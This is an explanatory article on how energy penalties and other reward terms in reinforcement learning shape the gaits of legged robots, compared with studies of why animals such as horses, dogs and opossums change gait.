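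In three of the five trials against these predators, the best prey did not react. They cruised straight ahead in their starting formation while the predator ate them one by one. The formation spaced them evenly, and a predator in this simulation could eat several prey at once if they were close together. Fleeing risked creating a cluster, so keeping formation kept losses predictable until the simulation ended. Every trial began from the same formation and ran for the same length of time. The strategy would lose much of its advantage with a random starting arrangement or a longer hunt.

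## What an energy cost does to a robot's gait

The simulated fish in the escape studies could spend only a fixed amount of energy. Designers of walking robots more often subtract a penalty proportional to motor power from the reward at every time step. Several groups have found that adding this one term can change hopping or rapid foot-tapping into a recognisable walk or trot. Which gait appears, and whether the robot moves at all, depends on the penalty's weight and the rest of the training set-up.

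### A window between waste and standing still

The usual penalty adds up mechanical power, torque times speed, over all the joints:

r = (tracking reward) − λ·Σ|τⱼ·q̇ⱼ|

Here τⱼ is the torque at joint j, q̇ⱼ is the joint's speed, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. The two parts of the reward conflict because moving at the commanded speed takes power, while standing still takes almost none.

Suppose a robot can use an efficient gait that slightly misses the commanded speed, use a wasteful gait that matches it exactly, or stand still.

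| Option | Tracking reward | Power | Total at λ = 0.001 | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 0.9 | 20 | 0.88 | **0.70** | −0.10 |
| Wasteful gait | 1.0 | 60 | **0.94** | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| Standing still | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

The efficient gait scores higher than the wasteful one when 0.9 − 20λ is greater than 1.0 − 60λ, so λ must be above 0.0025. It scores higher than standing still when 0.9 − 20λ is greater than 0.2, so λ must be below 0.035. The robot wastes energy if λ is below this range and stands still if λ is above it.

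The window also shifts with speed. If moving faster tripled the power both gaits use and left the tracking rewards unchanged, the window would run from about 0.0008 to 0.012. A weight of 0.02 would then produce the efficient gait at the lower speed but a motionless robot at the higher one.

Even a weight inside the window can fail, because the learner has to reach the efficient gait through small improvements. A clumsy first attempt at walking might earn 0.3 for tracking and use 60 units of power, for a total reward of −0.3 at λ = 0.01. Standing still earns more, so it can be a local optimum. Schperberg, Menner and Di Cairano (2025) warn in *Energy-Efficient Motion Planner for Legged Robots* that with heavy energy weights, robots often ignore speed commands or do not move at all.

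*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that, in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s, increasing the weight on the energy penalty made the robot use less power but follow the commanded speed less closely. Weights of 3 to 4 cut power use by more than 30 per cent and slightly increased the speed error. These numbers do not apply to other studies, because their rewards have different terms and scales.

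### Three speeds, three gaits

The founding result came from Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*. They used the Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg and has 12 motors, and gave it this reward:

r = −20·|vₓ − v\*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04·τᵀq̇ + 20·v\*

Here v\* is the target speed, vₓ the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed and ω the turning rate. The term τᵀq̇ is the total power of the motors. The last term is a survival bonus the robot receives at every step until the episode ends.

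No term in the reward depends on footfalls. The bonus also exactly cancels the penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot scores zero. A robot moving at the target speed v\* scores 20v\* − 0.04P, where P is its power. This score is positive as long as the gait uses less than 500 joules per metre. For a 12 kg robot, that is a cost of transport of about 4, which is a generous ceiling at any speed. For a moving robot, using an extra 50 watts lowers the reward as much as a speed error of 0.1 m/s.

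Fu and colleagues trained three policies, one for each target speed, on gently uneven simulated ground. Training each policy took about a day on one graphics processor. They then ran the policies on the real robot without retraining, using a second network to estimate properties such as friction and payload from the robot's recent movement.

At 0.375 m/s, the robot walked, setting its feet down in the order right front, left rear, left front, right rear. Each hind foot landed just before the front foot on the same side, as in a walking horse. At 0.9 m/s the robot trotted, with diagonal pairs of feet landing together, and at 1.5 m/s it bounced. The table compares its energy use in simulation with that of model-predictive control, a conventional method that plans forces a short time ahead. The researchers fixed the footfall pattern for that method in advance. The table also gives Froude numbers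 for the real robot and for three animals.

| | Walk | Trot | Bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed (m/s) | 0.375 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Energy per metre, learned policy | 30.7 | 41.2 | 90.7 |
| Energy per metre, model-predictive control | 87.0 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Froude number, A1 | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
| Froude number, sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Froude number, horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Froude number, dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

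The learned walk used 65 per cent less energy than the conventional one, but the learned bounce used only 3 per cent less. Some of the saving comes from how the legs swing, which the conventional controller did not optimise for energy, rather than from the choice of gait. A better test of that choice is to run the conventional controller with all three footfall patterns over a range of speeds. When Fu and colleagues did this, walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at intermediate speeds and bouncing at high speeds, similar to the pattern found by measuring oxygen use in horses.

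The close match between the robot's Froude numbers and those of sheep is weak evidence, because the sheep values mark the boundaries between gaits, while the robot's come from three speeds that the researchers chose. The real robot also ran at 1.714 m/s when its top target was 1.5 m/s. Judging by the published speeds and Froude numbers, its hips were about 0.27 m high, so its Froude number at top speed would have been 0.85, not 1.11, if it had met the target.

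The bounce is a pronk rather than a true gallop, because the robot's four feet landed at about the same time instead of one after another. The robot spent about half of each cycle in the air. The animal figures in that column, by contrast, include canters and gallops. In the robot's first few seconds at high speed, its front feet left the ground and landed before its hind feet, which Fu and colleagues describe as galloping, but it then settled into the bounce. One possible reason is a stopping rule that ended an episode if the body pitched by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which would favour gaits that keep the trunk level.

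### What else the three gaits needed

Fu and colleagues also removed parts of the set-up one at a time. Without the energy term, all three policies tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency, and at the highest speed the simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. Movements like these could burn out real motors. With the energy term, several other quantities that designers often penalise separately, including torque, foot slip and joint speed, also decreased during training. This shows that the robot needed some penalty on effort, but not necessarily on energy. Because these quantities decreased together, a penalty on torque alone might have produced the same gaits.

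Despite the title of Fu and colleagues' paper, minimising energy did not lead to natural gaits by itself. When they kept the energy term but trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits, with the body tilted to one side in the published examples. They found that uneven ground made the robot lift its feet higher and move more robustly. On flat ground, a policy can presumably save energy by barely lifting its feet and can rely on a posture that any bump would upset. Uneven terrain therefore served the same purpose as the foot-clearance reward that other designers use.

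The third change was to train one policy on all speeds at once, with the same kind of reward. It learned to walk and trot but not to bounce, and it trotted at high speeds where trotting wasted energy. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning to move and learning several gaits at the same time. Even the fixed-speed robot learned to stand still before it learned to move forward.

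To fix this, they trained a new policy to copy the three successful ones, then gradually reduced the weight on copying until only the reward remained. The new policy changed gait smoothly on the real robot as the commanded speed changed. Because it had started with examples of all three gaits, it is weaker evidence than the three separate policies that saving energy produces those gaits.

### Charging for energy per metre

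Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, explain the lost gait differently. Power rises with speed, so a fixed weight on power works only within a narrow range of speeds, as in the invented example above. They therefore divided power by the robot's own speed:

R_energy = exp(−Σ|τⱼ||q̇ⱼ| / (1000·|vₓ| + 500·|ω|))

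A robot that uses 100 watts at 1 m/s and one that uses 200 watts at 2 m/s both receive an energy term of 0.90. This term always lies between 0 and 1. The designer multiplies it by a weight α and adds it to a tracking reward on the same scale.

This scaling makes α = 1 a fairly safe choice. A robot that stands still when commanded to move at 1 m/s receives only 0.02 for tracking forward speed and at most 1 for energy. One that moves exactly as commanded receives 1 for tracking plus an energy reward that depends on its gait, so moving almost always gives a higher total. At α = 1.5 this no longer holds, and the trained robot stopped when commanded to go faster than about 1.9 m/s.

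With α = 1, a single policy made the Unitree Go1 robot change gait with speed. Liang and colleagues recorded the real robot using a four-beat walk, in which the feet land one at a time, up to about 0.4 m/s, and then a two-beat walk, in which diagonal pairs of feet land together, up to 1.1 m/s. Above that, the robot trotted, and from 1.7 m/s all four feet were briefly off the ground during the trot. It never galloped or bounced. The same settings also produced a change from walk to trot in a simulation of ANYmal C, another four-legged robot.

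This is good evidence that one policy can learn several gaits without teachers. But Fu and colleagues kept the weight on power at 0.04 for all three of their separate policies, and each learned a different gait, so a fixed weight does not always prevent different gaits from emerging. The two explanations are compatible if training one policy for many speeds makes the weight harder to choose.

The two studies also differ in ways that the gait names don't show. Liang and colleagues describe a four-beat walk in which both front feet land and then both rear feet, whereas front and rear feet alternate in the walk that Fu and colleagues recorded. When Liang and colleagues set the energy weight to zero, their robot bounced at every speed, although in the other study bouncing resulted from saving energy. Both findings may be right, since the robots, simulators and remaining reward terms all differed,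 but a bounce alone is weak evidence of whether a policy is energy-efficient.

Dividing the energy cost by speed did not make the method work on every robot. In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar reward to the AlienGo, a larger robot than the Go1. At α = 0.5, half the weight that had worked on the Go1, the policy cut joint effort so far that the real robot sank into a crouch and could not support itself.

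### Energy as a limit

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by setting a limit on energy instead. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, did this for BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg. Their method maximises the reward J subject to E ≤ b, where E is the energy used and b is the limit. To do this, it optimises

J − λ·(E − b).

The algorithm adjusts the weight λ automatically. λ starts at zero, grows while the robot exceeds the limit, and shrinks once the robot is below it. The robot can therefore begin learning to walk before the algorithm penalizes its energy use.

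For a target speed of 0.1 m/s, Huang and colleagues first tried an ordinary energy penalty with nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights did not save enough energy, and high ones caused frequent falls. They then tried energy limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules for a 24-second walk. The lowest limit that still gave stable walking within the allotted training was 60 joules, an average of 2.5 watts. The designer still has to search for a number, but a limit in joules has a physical meaning, and the search can start from the roughly 100 joules used by the robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

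On the real robot, at about 0.12 m/s, the policy with the energy limit used 1.7 watts, compared with 3.9 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 9.1 for model-predictive control. The robot also kept its knees straighter, stepped more lightly and bobbed less. Straight knees are a feature of economical human walking, and the reward had no term specifically for them. The robot did not learn to roll from heel to toe, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the extra effort this would take with BRUCE's legs.

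The designers specified much of BRUCE's walk in advance, however. The reward included a schedule for when each foot should touch the ground and target heights for the lifted feet and the body. A second limit enforced left-right symmetry, and without it the robot walked unnaturally. The energy limit made this pre-specified walk more economical, which is a more modest result than producing a gait from energy and speed alone.

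*Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding the policy that uses the least energy among those that perform the task best. The method trains two policies side by side. The first is trained only on the task reward, and the second is trained to save energy while matching the first one's task reward.

In the invented example, this method would produce the wasteful gait, because only that gait has a tracking reward of 1.0. A limit of 30 units of power would lead to the efficient gait, and a limit of 10 would leave the robot standing still. The choice between a penalty, a limit and a strict priority can change the gait, even though all three save energy in some sense.

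Mahankali and colleagues compared their method with ordinary energy penalties at nine weights, including zero, using three seeds each. On flat ground, their method tracked speed better than any of the penalties but used slightly more energy than the best-tuned one. On ground with up to 15 cm of roughness, ordinary training without an energy term performed poorly even on the task itself. The penalty evidently helped the robot learn the task as well as save energy, perhaps by discouraging useless movements early in training.

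Their measure of energy was also more realistic than most because it included the heating of the motors, so a robot used energy by holding a crouch even when its joints were still. Since the robot was always using energy, it could save some by ending the episode early, and they added a survival bonus to prevent this.

### Replications that found other gaits

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent test. It trained a Unitree Go2 on rough ground with a map of the terrain ahead, using 12 random seeds for each main version of the set-up. The reward had only two terms, speed tracking and a power penalty that grew gradually during training. The robot lost reward when it exceeded separate limits on quantities such as torque, joint speed and body tilt.

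Adding the power penalty changed the robot's gait from a bound to a trot and cut its cost of transport on flat ground from 1.18 to 0.28. Stronger penalties saved more energy but left the robot less able to cross difficult terrain. When Kordos and colleagues added rules about how long each foot should stay in the air and how many feet should touch the ground, the robot kept bounding despite the penalty, with a cost of transport of 0.43. Hand-written gait rules can therefore prevent a policy from finding a more efficient gait.

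The effect of the energy penalty also depended on the other limits. When Kordos and colleagues removed those limits, the cost of transport rose to 1.53, higher than without any penalty, as the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator.

This replicates the central claim that an energy cost changes the gait, with far better statistics than the original. It does not replicate the change of gait with speed, because the robot trotted at every commanded speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because they did not divide power by distance, whereas Liang and colleagues did. The single policy that lost its third gait in 2021 fits this explanation, since its penalty was not divided by distance either. A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, changing only whether power is divided by distance.

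Issa and colleagues found a different change of gait with speed. One policy controlled the joints, and another adjusted the rhythm and posture twice a second to save energy. The AlienGo paced at low speed, moving both legs on the same side together, then changed to a four-beat walk at moderate speed and a trot at higher speed. On the Go1, this method had a lower cost of transport than Liang and colleagues' method at most speeds, but a higher one below 0.5 m/s (0.76 against 0.57). A learned gait at low speed is therefore not necessarily the most efficient one available.

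One reason for the disagreement may be that the gaits use nearly the same amount of energy. *Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* compared four fixed gaits, training a separate policy for each. At 1 m/s, trotting had a cost of transport of 0.98 and pacing 1.00. At 1.5 m/s, pronking had the lowest, at 1.04, followed by trotting at 1.07. By comparison, the learned and conventional walks in the 2021 study differed by 65 per cent. How a robot performs a gait can matter much more than which gait it uses, and differences of 2 or 3 per cent are hard for a noisy search to detect.

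Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026), in *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, tested whether unconstrained learning finds the most energy-efficient gait. They imposed 11 footfall patterns on a simulated robot and let a policy learn how best to perform each one on slopes, stairs, gaps and rough ground. Trotting, the gait that reinforcement learning most often produces, was the most efficient in only about a quarter of the combinations of speed and terrain. On nearly flat ground, walks, ambles and paces usually used less energy. Another policy, trained with the same reward but free to coordinate its legs in any way, was usually not the most efficient. Bellegarda and Ijspeert conclude that unconstrained learning can remain stuck in local optima. But the reward did not specifically target the lowest cost of transport, so part of the gap may reflect a different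 goal.

They also found that a policy that learns to choose gaits while still learning to perform them usually settles on one. The policy that Fu and colleagues trained on all speeds at once, however, had kept two. Bellegarda and Ijspeert solved this by training the movements first, freezing them, and then training a second policy to choose among the 11 gaits. When rewarded for using less power, this second policy often walked on flatter ground and switched to bounding gaits to cross gaps and high steps.

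## Which goal explains a change of gait

Fu and colleagues showed that an energy penalty can lead a robot to walk at low speed and trot at a higher one. Animals may therefore change gait to save energy, but biologists have found other benefits that could also explain the change, including lower peak forces on the legs and more regular strides. More recently, roboticists have used reinforcement learning to argue that animals change gait to avoid falling instead.

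### Energy and force in horses

The energy explanation rests largely on a 1981 study of horses by Donald Hoyt and C. Richard Taylor. Taylor (1985), in *Force development during sustained locomotion*, recounts that horses moving over the ground chose the speed in each gait that used the least energy per metre. This minimum was the same for the walk, the trot and the gallop, so a horse can use the same energy to cover a kilometre at three quite different speeds if it uses the right gait for each.

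Between those speeds, the energy-use curves of two gaits cross. Biologists call the speed where they cross the energetically optimal transition speed. The slower gait uses less energy below that speed, and the faster gait uses less above it. If horses change gait to save energy, they should switch at about that speed.

Farley and Taylor (1991), in *A Mechanical Trigger for the Trot-Gallop Transition in Horses*, found that horses began to gallop at a speed where galloping used more energy than trotting. The switch reduced the peak forces on their muscles, tendons and bones, and presumably the risk of injury. When the horses carried weights, they switched at a lower speed but at the same level of force. Carrying weights takes more energy, so it might also have changed the speed above which galloping uses less energy than trotting, but that would not explain why the horses switched at the same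 force.

Taylor had already seen the drop in force in dogs. One dog's peak force on the ground rose from 1.3 times its body weight at a slow trot to 2.5 times at a fast trot. The force then fell to 1.5 times body weight when the dog switched to a slow gallop, even though it was moving faster. At a fast gallop the force reached 2.75 times body weight, more than at the fast trot, so dogs do not simply keep the force below a fixed limit. Taylor's hypothesis is about stress within the muscles, which depends on leverage and muscle size as well as the force on the ground.

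A later study made the energy explanation plausible again. In *The energetics of the trot–gallop transition*, Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues (2003) measured the fastest trot and the slowest gallop that horses would sustain. The fastest trot did not differ from the speed at which trotting and galloping used equal energy. Both limits were lower on a 10 per cent uphill slope. The two studies are compatible if horses can trot up to the equal-energy speed but often start to gallop before they reach it.

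### Regular strides in nine species

*Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds* (Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues, 2018) compares the energy explanation with the idea that animals change gait when their strides become irregular. Irregular strides make an animal more likely to trip or knock its legs together. The researchers used their own data on opossums, capuchin monkeys and dogs, along with published data on six other species. Their own animals had walked and trotted on a treadmill inside a chamber that recorded oxygen use. They measured irregularity as the variability of stride duration.

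The energy explanation predicts that animals switch at the speed where both gaits use the same amount of energy, and that they use less energy afterwards. The regularity explanation predicts that strides are most variable near the switch and more regular after it. The table shows what Granatosky and colleagues found for each species' change from a slower gait to the next faster one.

| Species | Speeds at which animals switched (m/s) | Speed at which energy costs cross (m/s) | Strides most variable near the switch? |
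|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia opossum | 1.10–1.21 | 1.07 | Yes |
| Tufted capuchin | 1.36–1.48 | 1.29 | Yes |
| Domestic dog | 1.16–1.39 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Brush-tailed bettong | 0.80–1.10 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Australian water rat | 0.43–0.64 | 0.52 | No |
| American mink | 1.03–1.16 | 0.93 | Yes |
| North American river otter | 1.05–1.20 | 1.13 | Yes |
| Svalbard rock ptarmigan | 0.75–1.00 | 1.04 | Yes |
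| Common ostrich | 2.20–2.49 | 1.82 | Yes |

Five species kept using the slower gait after the faster one had begun to use less energy, and the ptarmigan switched before that point. Only the bettong and the water rat met both predictions of the energy explanation. All nine species except the water rat met both predictions of the regularity explanation.

This counts against saving energy as an exact rule for when to switch gaits, but less strongly against it as the reason for having several. Two gaits use the same amount of energy at the speed where their energy curves cross, so an animal that switches a little early or late wastes very little. An opossum that starts trotting at 1.19 m/s instead of 1.07 m/s uses the less efficient gait only between those speeds, where the difference in energy is still small. Natural selection for saving energy would be weak there, even if it were strong at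 much higher or lower speeds.

The evidence for regularity also has weaknesses. Granatosky and colleagues noticed that near the switching speed, animals usually wavered between the two gaits before settling on one. A sample that mixes walking and trotting strides will vary more than a sample of either, so the change of gait may have caused some of the peak in variability, rather than the reverse. Each estimate of variability for dogs came from only 2 to 16 strides, and the researchers had to reconstruct the data for the six added species from published averages and graphs. Nearly all the animals were on treadmills, although ostriches running in the wild showed a similar peak.

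The study covered only the change out of the slowest gait, whereas Farley and Taylor studied the change from trot to gallop. The first change could therefore depend on regularity and the second on force.

None of these comparisons includes the energy used to switch gaits. Nauwelaerts, Aerts and Clayton, in *Energetic cost of transitioning between trot and gallop and back in horses*, point out that most earlier research used treadmills or compared gaits at a steady speed. Switching could use considerable energy, at least in robots. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert rewarded a simulated robot for using as much power as possible, it learned to switch gaits often, because each switch forced its legs into a new rhythm. If switching also takes an animal considerable energy, it would do well to delay the switch until it was sure of staying at the new speed.

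### What a switch is for and what sets it off

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the benefit of a gait change with its trigger. An animal may save energy by changing gait, yet use some other signal to decide when to change. Granatosky and colleagues point out that nobody has identified a sense that would let an animal detect how much energy it could save by switching. In an earlier study they cite, people who changed from a walk to a run felt that their effort had fallen by 26 per cent, while their energy use had risen by about 16 per cent. In a later study, however, most participants felt the greatest effort after they had started running.

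Granatosky and colleagues suggest that irregular strides are the signal to change gait and that saving energy is a secondary benefit. *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination*, which cites their results, treats the extra energy use as a consequence of instability. This is possible because an animal that keeps correcting its balance uses its muscles more. But if irregular strides also waste energy, stride regularity and energy use will usually improve together, so measuring them before and after a switch cannot show which one the animal is responding to.

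Reinforcement learning can separate the purpose of a gait change from its trigger. The reward determines the purpose, and the sensor readings determine what can trigger the change. Researchers can alter either the reward or the sensor readings without altering the other, which they cannot do with a horse.

### Avoiding falls as a goal

*Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions in learning agile quadrupedal locomotion* (Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2024) proposes that viability is the main reason for changing gait. A state is viable if some sequence of actions from it avoids a fall. A stumbling robot is still in a viable state if it can get a foot down in time. Viability differs from a stable rhythm, because a robot with a steady trot will still fall if it steps into a hole.

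They tested this on a simulated Unitree A1, the same model of robot that Fu and colleagues used. Their controller imitates a central pattern generator, a circuit in the spinal cord that produces the rhythm of walking. Each leg has an oscillator with a phase θ, which marks how far the leg is through its stride, and an amplitude r, which sets the length of the step. The phases follow

θ̇ᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ·wᵢⱼ·sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − φᵢⱼ).

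The first term, ωᵢ, is the leg's own frequency. The second pulls each pair of legs towards a chosen phase difference φ, with strength w. In a trot, φ is zero for diagonal pairs of legs and half a cycle for the others. If w is zero, the legs have no built-in coordination. A formula turns each leg's phase and amplitude into a foot position, and a motor controller moves the foot there.

The learned policy represents the brain. It adjusts the frequency and amplitude of each oscillator 100 times a second, so it learns how to use a rhythm that the designers supplied. On ground with gaps, it can also shift each foot's path forwards or backwards.

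### Walking and trotting on flat ground

On flat ground, Shafiee and colleagues chose the robot's gait in advance. They trained one policy with the oscillators coupled for a walk, at 0.3 to 1.0 m/s, and another with them coupled for a trot, at 0.9 to 2.1 m/s. They then compared the two policies' cost of transport and stride variability with data that Granatosky and colleagues had collected on dogs, opossums, capuchins and water rats.

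The robot's energy curves most resembled those of the dog and the opossum. Changing from walk to trot near the speed where both gaits used the same amount of energy also made its strides more regular, as it did in every species but the water rat. The robot's curves matched the animals' only in broad shape. Its walk became more regular again above that speed, but the animals no longer walked at those speeds, so no comparison was possible.

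The researchers also tested the robot in ways that would be hard with an animal. They pushed it sideways with forces of 190 to 400 newtons and recorded the largest push it always withstood. Near the crossing speed, the robot withstood harder pushes and its body rotated less when it trotted than when it walked.

Another measure came from a simplified model of walking, in which the body is a mass on a leg of constant height. In this model, a quantity called the divergent component of motion combines the position x and speed ẋ of the body:

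ξ = x + ẋ/ω₀, with ω₀ = √(g/h),

where g is gravity and h is the height of the mass. If the walker put its foot exactly at ξ, it would come to rest above that foot. Otherwise, the distance between ξ and the foot grows exponentially until the next step. If that distance is γ at the start of a step that lasts T seconds and has length L, then at the start of the next step it is

γ′ = γ·e^(ω₀T) − L.

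The walker can keep the distance γ from growing only if γ is no larger than L/(e^(ω₀T) − 1), where L and T are the length and duration of its longest, quickest step. Beyond that limit, a fall is certain. For a hypothetical walker 0.3 m high that can take 0.3 m steps in 0.2 seconds, the limit is 14 cm. If γ starts at 13 cm, the walker's best step reduces it to about 11 cm. If γ starts at 15 cm, it grows to about 17 cm even with the best step, and grows further with the next.

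When the robot changed from walk to trot, the sideways part of this distance became smaller, which suggests that it was further from falling. But the exact limit applies to a two-legged walker with one foot on the ground, so the distance is only a rough guide for a four-legged robot. It was misleading above 1.2 m/s, where the trotting robot withstood harder pushes as it went faster even though the distance was increasing.

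These tests show that changing to a trot made the robot safer, but it also saved energy and made the strides more regular, so the tests cannot show which of these goals explains the change. No gait change emerged on its own, because the researchers had chosen both gaits in advance.

Shafiee and colleagues also found a possible problem with the classic evidence from horses. To measure energy use over a wide range of speeds, Hoyt and Taylor had briefly trained horses to walk and trot at speeds where they would normally use another gait. Shafiee and colleagues imitated this by training policies over narrow speed ranges, such as 0.85 to 0.95 m/s for the trot, and then changing the stride length by hand. The robot's cost of transport rose steeply outside the range used in training, much like the horses'. A policy trained to trot over the full range had a flatter cost curve.

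A horse may therefore use more energy at an unusual speed partly because it has had little practice at that speed. If so, the steep curves result partly from the horse's habits and cannot fully explain those habits. The comparison with the robot is loose, because the horses had at least some training at the new speeds and the robot had none.

### From trot to pronk

A gait change did emerge on a course of eight gaps, each 14 to 20 cm wide, with only 14 cm of ground between them. The robot is about 36 cm long. For this course, Shafiee and colleagues removed the coupling between the oscillators, so the policy had to coordinate the legs itself.

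The robot trotted up to the first gap and then pronked across the course, with all four feet landing together. It also sped up from about 1 m/s to as much as 1.5 m/s, although speeds above 1 m/s earned no extra reward. The change of gait caused this change of speed, whereas in most animal studies the speed changes first and the gait follows.

Pronking used more energy, with the cost of transport rising from 0.84 before the gaps to 0.93 on them. Peak forces on the feet also rose. Strides became more regular, as the variability of stride duration fell from 0.38 to 0.31 and that of stride length from 0.44 to 0.35. On these figures, neither saving energy nor limiting force can explain the switch.

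A real A1 robot crossed four gaps of up to 30 cm at 1.3 m/s, changing from a trot to a pronk and back. The researchers supplied the positions of the gaps from a matching simulation, so the robot did not have to detect them.

To find out what triggered the change of gait, Shafiee and colleagues trained policies with different sensors. The distance from the front feet to the next gap was enough for a high success rate, but a policy given only the distance from the middle of the body crossed 23 per cent of the gaps. The successful robot put its hind feet roughly where its front feet had been, as cats do when they walk, so it did not need to sense the ground in front of its hind feet. The trigger was therefore the sight of a gap ahead, and the robot changed gait before its strides could become irregular. An animal approaching a ditch could do the same, but irregular strides would remain a plausible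 trigger on flat ground, where there is no gap to see.

In another test, they coupled the oscillators again to force a single gait. Success fell to 48 per cent with a walk, 13 per cent with a trot and 25 per cent with a bound. Shafiee and colleagues conclude that the robot changed to a pronk to avoid falling into the gaps. But they did not report forcing a pronk, so the test does not show whether the robot needed to change gait or could have pronked all the way.

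### Sixty-four versions of the reward

To compare the possible goals directly, Shafiee and colleagues trained policies with four weights (zero, low, medium and high) on each of three reward terms: viability, energy use and peak force. The low and medium weights were about 10 and 50 per cent of the high one. This gave 64 combinations. They tested each policy on 2,400 gaps.

The best policy, with a high weight on viability and low weights on energy and force, crossed 99.25 per cent of the gaps. A policy with a medium weight on viability and none on energy or force came second with 98.67 per cent, a difference of only about 14 gaps. There was only one policy for each combination, so the order of these two could easily depend on chance. Still, the robot could learn to cross without any reward for saving energy or limiting force, and heavy penalties on energy use or force made it much less successful.

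In two other policies with success rates above 98 per cent, energy use fell when the robot began to pronk. Neither policy had been trained with a penalty for using energy, and Shafiee and colleagues suggested in a reply to reviewers that the robot's trot under these policies was already wasteful. Peak forces, however, rose in every policy that crossed more than half the gaps.

All 16 policies with zero weight on viability stood still, as did 14 of the 16 with a low weight. The other two walked up to the first gap and stopped. Shafiee and colleagues count this as evidence that viability is the most important term.

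### What the viability term rewarded

The term's name is misleading. Shafiee and colleagues write in their methods section that they "promote viability by rewarding forward progress without falling". The robot received reward for moving forwards, and the episode ended if its body dropped below 15 cm. A fall mattered because it cut off the reward for further progress.

This changes how to interpret the robots that stood still. Without the viability term, nothing rewarded them for moving, and the remaining terms only penalised them for using power, hitting the ground hard or tilting, so standing still was their best option. It also carried little risk of falling on flat ground. These policies support the energy studies' finding that a robot needs a reward for moving before it will move.

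Shafiee and colleagues explained this choice in the journal's published *Peer Review File*, after a reviewer asked how they had quantified viability. They replied that forward progress indicates that the robot can cross the gaps without falling. That is true on this course, but it means the experiment never varied the importance of avoiding falls separately from the importance of moving forward. One way to do so would be to keep the reward for progress but, after each fall, set the robot back on its feet at the far side of the gap. If it still learned to pronk, avoiding falls would not be the reason.

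Another reviewer objected that a course of gaps is a special environment, unlike the flat ground on which animals usually change gait. Shafiee and colleagues agreed that the gaps had induced the change and removed a sentence linking gait changes to speed from the abstract. They also added the pushing tests to show that one gait can be safer than another even on flat ground.

The same reviewer asked what the learning contributed, since the oscillators already supplied a rhythm. In response, the researchers froze the policy's outputs at three randomly chosen moments while the robot was trotting at 2.2 m/s. The robot failed to move forward in one case and fell in the other two. The learned adjustments were therefore necessary at that speed, but the test doesn't show that learning helped choose the trot.

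The published paper still suggests that viability could be the "universal and primary objective" of gait changes, because it was the only factor that improved both on flat ground and over gaps. That argument depends heavily on the two settings. On flat ground almost every factor improved, and the gaps were chosen so that falling was the main danger. A course that risked overloading the robot's legs might have made force look like the universal factor. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a robot will adopt a gait that uses more energy and puts more force on its legs when it cannot otherwise cross the gaps.

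### Eleven gaits on seven terrains

If the reason for changing gait depends on the situation, researchers need to compare many gaits in many situations. Bellegarda and Ijspeert did this in 2026 by imposing 11 footfall patterns on one policy with a similar oscillator controller. They found that the trot was the most energy-efficient in only about a quarter of cases. They also found that a policy free to form its own gait was usually not the best.

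The comparison covered slopes and stairs in both directions, gaps, rough ground and fields of blocks, each at five levels of difficulty and four speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s. In each of the 140 conditions, gaits were compared to find which had the lowest cost of transport, the steadiest body and the smoothest joint movement. The same gait was rarely best on all three measures. The trot kept the body steadiest in more than half the conditions, which may help explain why it is so common in robots whose rewards penalise body rotation. Over wide gaps, bounds and gallops used the least energy.

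Every gait was best in at least one condition on at least one measure. Even the pronk kept the body steadiest on a few staircases, where its rhythm happened to suit the steps. Bellegarda and Ijspeert take this as a sign that animals have many gaits because no single one suits every situation. But 140 conditions and three measures gave 420 chances to come first, and the researchers counted gaits within 5 per cent of each other as tied, so a single win is weak evidence that a gait is useful. The pattern across terrains, with walks on easy ground and bounds over gaps, is more convincing.

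The results also weaken one part of the 2024 study. Most of the imposed gaits crossed the gaps with near-perfect success, whereas imposed gaits in the 2024 study had succeeded only 13 to 48 per cent of the time. The newer course had wider gaps, up to 55 cm in training, but at least 25 cm of ground between them, compared with 14 cm before. The newer policy could also adjust its body height and how high it lifted its feet. The earlier low success rates therefore seem to reflect a particular course and controller more than a general need to change gait.

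This comparison is imperfect because the coupling fixes the rhythm of the oscillators but not when each foot touches the ground. As the gaps widened, walking, trotting and pronking robots increasingly had no ground beneath a foot when it was due to land. In a supposed pronk over the widest gaps, the front feet landed before the hind feet. Some successful crossings therefore did not use the gait that the researchers had imposed.

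The policy that was free to form its own gait moved much like a galloping animal, with long, slow steps. It crossed the terrains about as reliably as the policy made to gallop. It usually had the smoothest joint movement, but seldom the lowest energy use or the steadiest body. The training reward did not target any of these measures individually.

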